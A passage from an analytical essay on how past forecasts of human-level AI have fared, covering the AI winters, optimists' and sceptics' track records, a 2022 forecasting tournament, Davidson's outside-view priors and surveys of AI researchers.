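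Muehlhauser also guessed, with hindsight, what he would have believed at the time. He thought he could easily have joined the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of reading, especially if he had mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thought, his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce.

### AI winters

The first AI winter, or collapse in funding and interest, began gradually. In 1966 an official American committee found that no computer could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks couldn't do, and funding for that research then almost disappeared. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report that led the British government to stop supporting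 AI research at all but two universities. The American defence research agency cut its spending on AI at about the same time.

Historians disagree about how severe this AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field, called the decade from 1975 a boom, because the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up. Muehlhauser's sources agree more closely about what researchers believed. By the mid-1970s, most had realised that human-level AI would be very hard and had become careful about promising it.

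The next boom was about *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, at a panel discussion where the chairman, Drew McDermott, worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. Funding and interest fell again towards the end of the decade.

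Muehlhauser thinks the hype of the 1980s was mostly about selling narrow programs. If so, the second AI winter shows that investors overestimated a product, but it is only weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

Robin Hanson, who worked in AI during the expert-systems boom, thought in 2019 that the current boom resembled the earlier ones. He had a point, since the expert-systems boom also had satisfied customers. But no AI winter has followed in the seven years since. The present boom is also many times larger, which would make a collapse more costly but doesn't make one more likely.

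Even if Hanson turns out to be right, his comparison gives little support to the claim that human-level AI is centuries away. Historians date the two AI winters differently, but neither lasted much more than a decade, and researchers kept working through both. Adding a ten-year winter to a forecast of human-level AI in twenty years would extend it to about thirty.

### Was AI always twenty years away?

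From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, hardly any expert publicly predicted that human-level AI was twenty years away, contrary to the popular joke that it has been twenty years away ever since researchers started working on it. In a collection of 65 published forecasts by individuals, Muehlhauser found only three from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power, and none had much to do with expert systems.

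*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to test the joke. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of these 95 into a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the named year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance, and the median answer if the forecast came from a group. If the prediction was only for partial AI, or was for superintelligence, he used the date unchanged.

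Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster was writing. That cluster is 36% of the total, far more than if the dates had been spread evenly over a century, but almost two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it. Predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven were for dates after 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. They rejected the idea because only 12 of these predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

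By 2012, the dates in 15 of the 95 predictions had passed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead those forecasters had looked, and the graph resembled the one for everyone else. They suggested that newer forecasts might contain the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a 1990 prediction of AI in forty years couldn't have failed by 2012. The predictions that had failed by then would tend to be short-range ones, whether or not short-range forecasts are less accurate.

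Their most influential claim was that there was no sign that experts added anything. They divided the forecasts into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and nearly the same share of each group, somewhat more than a third, fell in the cluster. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim two years later.

The claim came from a misread spreadsheet. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how the forecaster had reached the date, and a possible entry was "expert authority". This meant roughly that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. 62 predictions had that label, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread it.

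As a result, both groups contained a mixture of experts and non-experts. Five people, including Good and Moravec, were in both. Marcus Hutter, a well-known AI theorist, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article, counted as an expert.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
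|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The data are very sparse, as Armstrong warned, but the groups no longer look alike. The joke fits people who had chosen to work on AGI fairly well and futurists almost as well, but not other AI researchers, who were nearly as likely to name a date more than 75 years away. People presumably join a project to build AGI because they expect it to succeed, so their forecasts would be early even if the field as a whole had no bias.

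The cluster therefore remains after the correction, though it is weaker, and forecasters still disagree widely. The finding about life expectancy didn't use the faulty column, so the correction doesn't affect it. The claim that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts no longer holds. That claim was about how similar their dates were, so it couldn't have shown which group was more accurate.

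The collection may also be unrepresentative. The people who assembled it worked for an institute concerned with AI risk. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts he examined came from three sources: the founders of the field, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Forecasts of a distant date are also less likely to be published.

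Muehlhauser thinks a milder version of the joke is worth taking seriously. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may avoid forecasts under ten years, because nobody can see a path to it, and over fifty, because that feels overconfident, so they always choose something in between. In 2015 he judged by eye from a graph of past forecasts that the median predicted date had moved about one year later with each calendar year. Forecasts that recede as fast as time passes contain very little information. In more recent surveys, the predicted dates have moved earlier.

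### Forecasts from the past decade

Recent forecasts are easier to check because many are about particular tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of how well machines would read images. Even a program that read every scan perfectly wouldn't do the rest of the job, which includes advising other doctors and talking to patients. Hinton misjudged what it takes for a capability to replace a worker, and forecasters can make that mistake however well they understand the technology.

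In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September at the latest. Nothing suggests that this happened across the software industry. His own company, Anthropic, came a little closer, reporting in *When AI builds itself* that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, eight months after his deadline.

Amodei was wrong about the date. But Anthropic reported that AI's share of its code had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who heard his forecast that spring and predicted 10% a year later would have been much further off than he was. The 80% figure comes from Anthropic itself, and it doesn't mean that AI did 80% of the work, because code is easier to produce than useful software.

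The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many numerical predictions, in April 2025. When Lifland and Kokotajlo of the project graded the predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later grading put it at about 75%. At these rates, events that the scenario fits into twelve months would take about sixteen to eighteen months.

That is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, but the forecasters graded their own predictions. More importantly, the predictions whose dates have passed are the least controversial ones. The scenario's most dramatic claims concern what happens after AI takes over AI research, and a forecaster could be nearly right about events up to that point and still be completely wrong about what follows.

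Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, had earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast up to 2026 that he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, models that reason through a problem in written steps, and American restrictions on AI chip exports. Some developments came sooner than he expected. He thought AI would match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system built by Meta was playing at a strong human level in 2022. He also seems to have overestimated how far AI propaganda would divide the internet.

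One good forecast could be luck, and people remember this one because it did well. Many others wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and nobody has graded them all. Still, Kokotajlo made many specific claims in one document, and those are harder to get right by chance than a single date.

### What the failures imply

Armstrong and Sotala give a good reason why predicted dates for human-level AI should be unreliable. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. The first human-level AI is a unique event, and someone who predicts its date may wait decades to find out. Simon, for example, waited forty years for the outcome of his chess prediction.

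A reader should therefore give less weight to anyone who announces a date. Suppose a company head claims a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and a reader would otherwise have said 10%. If the reader gives the claim a quarter of the weight, the combined estimate is 20%. If more failed predictions come to light and the weight falls to a twentieth, the estimate falls to 12%. As the weight shrinks, the estimate approaches 10% but never falls below it.

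Failed forecasts alone are also no more evidence that human-level AI is centuries away than that it is a decade away, because every forecast that comes due before it arrives will fail in either case. Imagine somebody who predicted every year from 1956 onwards that it would arrive within ten years. If it arrives in 2036, the first 70 forecasts were wrong and the next ten were right. If it arrives in 2336, the first 70 were also wrong. In both cases, about 60 of the forecasts have come due and failed by 2026, and the rest still have time to run.

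A computer did eventually beat the world chess champion in a match. Someone who predicted in 1986 that this would happen within ten years would have been wrong, as Simon was, but the same prediction made in 1988 would have been right, even though the record of failed forecasts looked just as bad by then.

A sceptic can reply that forecasters may be too early by a consistent factor, so their forecasts could be corrected. Simon's chess forecast was too short by a factor of four. If his twenty-year forecast for machines doing "any work that a man can do" was wrong by the same factor, it will come true in 2040. Corrected the same way, a forecast made today of five years to human-level AI would become twenty. The factor would have to be forty to turn five years into two hundred, and no forecast from this record that has since come true was off by nearly that much. But this comparison is biased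 towards small errors because it leaves out the worst forecasts, which still haven't come true. Simon made his twenty-year forecast 66 years ago, and nobody knows how much longer it will take to come true.

The quality of the evidence behind the forecasts has also changed. In 1957 Simon had only a handful of small programs and no measurements of how fast they were improving. Forecasters now have several years of data on what AI systems can do, though the data have the flaws that METR and its critics describe. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI in 1965, would have recognised the danger in arguing that the evidence is better now. He saw a pattern in which early success led to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. The people making those claims always thought their evidence was good.

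Forecasters can partly answer Dreyfus by publishing predictions for the next year or two and letting other people grade them. This gives them some of the feedback Simon never had. *AI 2027* has earned some trust this way for its forecasts of programming and test scores, but none yet for its forecast of superintelligence.

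## How have predictions that advanced AI was far off turned out?

Sceptics have also made predictions, but a claim that AI is a long way off is harder to check than a claim that it will arrive in 1978, because it can go decades without being proved wrong. The most useful sceptical predictions are the few that were specific enough to be tested.

### Hubert Dreyfus and other early critics

In *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation, Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and ridiculed its claims. He said that the optimism of 1965, when he wrote the paper, would fade and that decent chess programs were still a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues found these predictions remarkably good for a time when computers were still new. Dreyfus also had good reasons for them, because human language is ambiguous and people rely on context to understand it.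 People also recognise objects largely through unconscious processes, which a programmer can't easily write down as rules.

Dreyfus then took the argument too far, writing that "the boundary may be near" for computers and that people would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and Jeopardy!, and they translate most texts well enough for people to follow. Dreyfus described the obstacles correctly but didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods to overcome them. He later said he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this and judge him by what he wrote in 1965, and optimists should be judged the same way.

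Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made a similar mistake when they went beyond their proofs about simple neural networks and doubted that more complex ones would achieve much. Gary Marcus, who shares many of their doubts, calls this "unduly pessimistic" in his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022).

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could answer questions in Chinese without understanding them, just as a person could by following written instructions. He put no limit on how well such a program might perform, so his main argument isn't much of a prediction. But he also criticised AI researchers of his day for attaching labels such as "big" and "block" to symbols and treating that as understanding. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as a prediction that the approach would fail, and researchers did largely abandon it.

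Dreyfus's predictions turned out far better than the Dartmouth group's, though the group had looked far more reliable. A careful reader in 1965 would probably have dismissed Dreyfus because he was an outsider with no experience of AI, contradicting people who had built the programs. Outsiders are still usually wrong, so Armstrong and colleagues conclude only that the experts should have been less certain.

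### The 2022 tournament

A forecasting tournament in 2022 provides a better test, because people had to give probabilities in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months, and it is the same tournament in which superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 superforecasters and experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

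By the summer of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that forecasters had assigned to the actual results:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
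| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, an annual competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On average, the superforecasters had given these four results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The four errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them.

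The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air were 32 and 60 times too high, respectively.

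Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasts based on trends rather than personal judgement, at least for a few years ahead.

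The tournament provides less evidence about the distant future, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100.

### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

The usual measure of such forecasts is the *Brier score*. If *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for one yes-or-no question is

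(*p* − *o*)².

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored about 0.84. Both did much worse than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25.

A single bad score can be bad luck. If a forecaster gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events, about one of them should happen. If exactly one does, the forecaster scores 0.95 on it and almost zero on the others, for an excellent average of about 0.02. The Olympiad result is stronger evidence of a mistake because the other three AI results were also better than the superforecasters expected.

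Superforecasters are still good at forecasting other things. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that they beat AI systems on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and only a fraction of the questions have answers so far. But if the result is right, a general lack of skill doesn't explain the superforecasters' trouble predicting AI progress.

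### Gary Marcus

Marcus's best-known prediction is the title of his March 2022 essay, but the text is more cautious. He wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, "may" already be running into the limits of scaling. He noted that bigger models had become more fluent but not more trustworthy, and that the observed link between size and performance might not last. He thought progress would very likely require combining neural networks with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. As evidence, he cited a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program easily beat the best deep-learning entries.

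The title of Marcus's essay was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the time horizons that METR measures have since grown from about 30 seconds to about a working week. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That narrower claim has held up better, since much of the recent progress came from new training methods rather than from larger models alone. But those methods are still deep learning. In 2026 a model working without mathematical software disproved the unit distance conjecture, which makes the case for explicit symbols look weaker than it did in 2022. Marcus could fairly reply that coding agents are useful largely because they run ordinary programs, which are symbolic.

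He was also right about some practical matters. In the same essay he pointed out that AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist, and that driverless cars would have trouble with unusual situations, such as a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road.

Marcus has since made predictions with deadlines. For 2024 he predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, a price war, little lasting advantage for any company and no massive advance. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025), he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 to be more or less right, except possibly for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The exception was important because reasoning models led to much of the progress of 2025. He also admitted he had been wrong about investors.

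In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. One of them was that AGI wouldn't arrive that year, which was right, while Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was wrong.

Marcus's score calls for caution because he graded himself, and forecasters tend to grade their own predictions generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, commissioned a review that found 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 correct. When Armstrong and colleagues gave a larger set of Kurzweil's statements to nine volunteers, 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true".

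The other problem is that "no AGI this year" is an easy prediction. Someone who had made it every year since 1956 would have been right every time so far. If human-level AI arrives in 2036, that person will have been right 80 times out of 81 without ever predicting the event that mattered. Marcus's forecast that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 therefore counts for less than a riskier prediction about what AI will be unable to do.

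Marcus's October 2025 article, *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, is a better test because he gave detailed reasons. He cited the disappointing release of GPT-5, an exaggerated claim from OpenAI about mathematics, and Andrej Karpathy's view that AGI was a decade away and that agents weren't close to working. The title's conclusion may still be right. But Karpathy changed his mind about agents within two months, and the unit distance result came seven months after the article.

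### Andrej Karpathy

Karpathy is an unusual case because he builds AI systems and had worked at OpenAI and Tesla. He forecast that working agents were ten years away, but abandoned that forecast two months later, after trying the coding agents of late 2025.

His low opinion of agents that October may have been accurate for the ones he had used, but he underestimated how fast they would improve, at least at programming. His reversal shows how quickly an expert's impression of current systems can go out of date. It doesn't show that he was wrong about AGI, since his ten years run until 2035 and coding agents are a long way from doing every kind of cognitive work.

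Sceptics' doubts about AI agents held up better outside programming in 2025, since no other kind of work had an equivalent of the successful coding agents. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to select an option from a menu on a property website. Marcus told Newport that the underlying technology would never deliver what companies had promised. That is a much bolder claim, and it remains unresolved.

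### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most thorough record of any sceptic. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and began studying AI in 1976. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he argued that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first successful demonstration.

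Most of Brooks's dates are the earliest he thought something could happen. The table gives some of them and shows where each prediction stood in 2026, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction | Earliest date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 5 cities in 2025 and planned to reach 10 |
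| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A laboratory robot can find its way around almost any home | 2026 | no demonstration |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | no reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| Driverless taxis go anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close since 2024 |
| The field agrees on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 (2027 at the latest) | large language models, in 2023 |

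Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. His assessment is largely fair for cars and robots. He also keeps a list of 20 predictions that industry executives made around 2017 about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none has come true.

Two of Brooks's verdicts on his own predictions are too generous. One concerns Waymo, whose driverless taxis seem to have arrived eight years before his earliest date. Brooks objects that the cars aren't truly driverless because people help them remotely. He has a point, since when the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars requested human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. But for the 50-city prediction he has agreed to count services that use remote helpers. By that standard his 2032 prediction has failed,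 unless Waymo's limits on where it picks people up and drops them off mean that its service doesn't count.

Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would be something beyond deep learning. He was right that something new would take over in 2023 and that researchers had already published the key idea, though he admits he didn't know it would be language models. Language models are deep neural networks, however, so they don't fit that part of his prediction.

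The format of Brooks's predictions also favours him. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so the forecaster isn't penalised even if the date is much too early or the event never happens. Brooks recognises this. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong" in the 2030s.

### Test scores and deployment

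Brooks distinguishes between the speeds of research, hype, deployment by companies and economic change. Most of the sceptics' errors were about research. The superforecasters underestimated AI's test scores, Marcus underestimated how far deep learning would go, and Karpathy expected coding agents to take longer to become useful. Sceptics did better on deployment, especially when a machine had to work in the physical world. The optimists' errors about radiologists and self-driving cars concerned deployment.

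Waymo's service was an exception to this pattern, arriving sooner than Brooks expected. He was also surprised by how quickly SpaceX expanded its use of the Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. A physical technology can spread quickly once it works reliably and somebody pays for it.

Sceptics have been worse at predicting what AI systems can do than how quickly the technology spreads through the economy. If this pattern holds, they are more likely to be wrong about human-level AI, which depends on capability, than about transformative AI, which also has to be widely adopted. However, many of their errors about capability concerned tidy tests that leave out judgement and long, messy projects. Even slow deployment doesn't mean centuries, and Brooks thinks a technology needs decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to reshape the world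 economy.

### Which predictions people remember

This record is small and isn't a random sample, because bad predictions make good anecdotes. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which carried ten people. People rarely remember a sceptic who correctly said that something wouldn't happen, because no event reminds them of the prediction. In 1973, 42% of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed said that human-level AI was more than 50 years away. They were right, but they are much less famous than Herbert Simon.

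Armstrong and colleagues warn that people unconsciously revise their past predictions and come to believe they were right, and sceptics can do this too. Marcus and Brooks deserve credit for publishing their predictions, which is unusual. Most people who call AI hype never give a date, so nobody can include them in the count.

The tournament also has a selection problem, because a question about when AI will first do something can be resolved early only if AI does it early. The Olympiad question has been resolved, while the question about the date of the first advanced AI is still open. Early results could make cautious forecasters look worse than they will in the end. Selection doesn't explain the three benchmark results, since a benchmark has a score on any given date, high or low.

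### Scoring a forecast of centuries

A prediction that human-level AI is at least two centuries away can't be confirmed until the 2220s, though it could be proven wrong at any time before then. The absence of human-level AI today doesn't favor this prediction over a forecast of 2040, because both imply it.

Predictions that can be checked sooner can partly substitute for a test of the claim that human-level AI is centuries away. AI has already progressed much faster in language than Hanson's respondents implied when they reported the pace of progress in their subfields. Hanson was also "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't arrive within thirty years, which can be checked in the early 2050s. Brooks expects no AI with the continuous existence of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old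 does before 2050.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about advanced AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, that will be very weak evidence for the more sceptical superforecasters, because they gave that outcome only about 1.09 times as much probability as the experts did (99% against 91%).

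A better stand-in would be a question on which the two sides strongly disagree, so that either answer is informative. One possibility is whether the length of real company tasks that AI agents can complete will double within two years. Suppose someone who expects human-level AI within decades gives this an 80% chance, and someone who expects it to take centuries gives it 20%. Either way, one of them will have given the actual result four times as much probability as the other.

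## How much probability is left for a date centuries away?

The best argument for giving a lot of probability to a date centuries away starts from the fact that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. It doesn't rely on claims about hype or missing abilities.

### Seventy failed years

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, turned this fact into probabilities. He treated each year since the Dartmouth workshop as a trial that might have produced AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. Suppose somebody's best guess before the first trial is 1 in *k*. Each failure lowers the guess, and in the simplest version of the model it is 1 in *k* + *m* after *m* failures. The chance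 that the next *n* years fail too is then

(*k* − 1 + *m*) / (*k* − 1 + *m* + *n*).

By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failures. The median wait is *k* + 69 years, the value of *n* at which the formula equals one half.

| Chance given to the first year | Median wait from 2026 | Chance of AGI by 2100 | Chance of waiting over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 71 years | 51% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 169 years | 30% | 46% |
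| 1 in 300 | 369 years | 17% | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,069 years | 6% | 84% |

So an outside view can produce a forecast of centuries without any estimate of how far the field has come. The 369 years in the third row are close to the 372 that AI Impacts got from Hanson's survey only by coincidence, since the two calculations share no data.

Most of the 369 years come from the starting guess. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the median wait was already 299 years in 1956, and seventy years without success have added only 70 more. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she first put the daily chance of rain at 1 in 2, she should now put it at 1 in 12. If she first put it at 1 in 50, she should lower it only to 1 in 60, because ten dry days are about what she expected.

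Seventy years of failure to build AGI is weaker evidence for a distant date than sceptics think. Davidson found that the failures are a good reason to doubt very early dates. But anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must be relying mainly on a starting assumption, from before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Where the starting guess comes from

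A first-year chance of 1 in 2, which may look neutral, comes from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

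Davidson instead looked for comparable cases. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. After adjusting for the list containing only successes, he got a cautious estimate of 1 in 300 and an optimistic one of 1 in 50. He estimated about 1 in 170 from famous mathematical conjectures, though he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. Technologies that transform work and society have been so rare that they suggested a figure below 1 in 130.

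He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all of these arguments fairly weak. Across that range, the median wait for AGI runs from 169 years to more than a thousand, so a sceptic can't use the method to decide whether to expect AGI in the 2190s or the 3090s.

A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's model, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The objection has some force, since nothing built in 1956 could have been AGI. Davidson tested versions of the model in which researchers have to complete several steps. These gave almost no chance of success in the early years, but after about fifty years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The estimates are close because none of the models includes information about how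 many steps are left.

Someone could also start counting much earlier, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. If the trials began in 5000 BC, a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a median wait of about 7,300 years. But technology hardly changed in most of those years. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years.

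### Counting researchers or computing power

The same reasoning applies to the years since 1956, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970. In a second version of the model, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the total research ever done as a trial. Overall American research grew by about 4.3% a year in the twentieth century, while the number of AI papers had recently grown by about 11% a year. At that rate, each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. With a starting guess of 1 in 300, the median wait then falls from 369 years to about 190.

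Even 190 years is misleading, because it assumes that the field keeps growing by 11% a year, which would multiply the number of researchers by about 400 million. Basing the estimate on the number of researchers raises the probability of an early date while the field is growing fast, but the probability of later dates depends on when that growth stops.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. The table gives Davidson's central estimates from 2021.

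| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the largest system's computing | 15% |

For the third row, he cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run in 2036 would use $100 million worth of computing. Companies reached that sum many years early, so the trials have come faster than that assumption implied. This helps the optimists less than it seems to, because the trials since 2021 have also failed.

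A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the post that introduced Davidson's work to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested counting the people who wonder when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling period, so a randomly chosen one should expect AGI soon. But someone in 1965 could have made the same argument and would have been wrong.

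Davidson combined the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. His central estimate left 80% for a date after 2100 or never, which supports the sceptics more than most published calculations do, even though he was working for a foundation worried about advanced AI.

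### What the outside view leaves out

Davidson didn't intend the 20% as a final forecast. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told each year only the number of researchers, the amount of computing and whether AGI existed yet. He excluded all evidence about how close the field is, including chatbots, coding agents and machine-checked proofs, and acknowledged that some people consider such evidence the most important.

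Taking AI's progress since 2021 into account can change the answer a great deal. A 20% chance of AGI by 2100 means odds of one to four. If that progress is four times as likely in a world where AGI arrives this century as in one where it doesn't, the odds become even, or 50%. If it is 16 times as likely, they become four to one, or 80%. Someone who thinks success on well-defined tests and proofs is weak evidence of general ability might choose a factor of only two, which gives 33% by 2100 and leaves two-thirds for later or never.

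A factor as low as two is hard to defend, because progress in language and programming was much faster than the veterans' estimates implied. But no one can calculate the factor, and people who agree on every fact can choose different ones.

### Asking AI researchers directly

According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so the answers are comparable. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers now give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first survey. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

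It also asks when all occupations will be fully automatable, and gets much later dates.

| Asked in | Machines can do every task | All occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These two columns are very hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

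*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. But AI Impacts asked when occupations would be *automatable*, which requires only that machines be able to do them. Respondents may have answered as if asked when machines will have replaced all workers, in which case the explanation would make sense. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a post about the 2023 results, Zvi wondered whether respondents really expected people to have AI that is better at everything and then leave it unused for generations. He noted that the survey's authors were confused too.

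Sceptics can cite the 2023 survey's 50% chance that full automation will come after 2116, while their opponents can cite its median of 2047 for a different question. In the latest survey, the choice of question moves the median by 56 years, whereas eight years of AI progress moved the answer to the first question by only 19. The date for full automation of occupations also moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that respondents never had a firm opinion about the twenty-second century.

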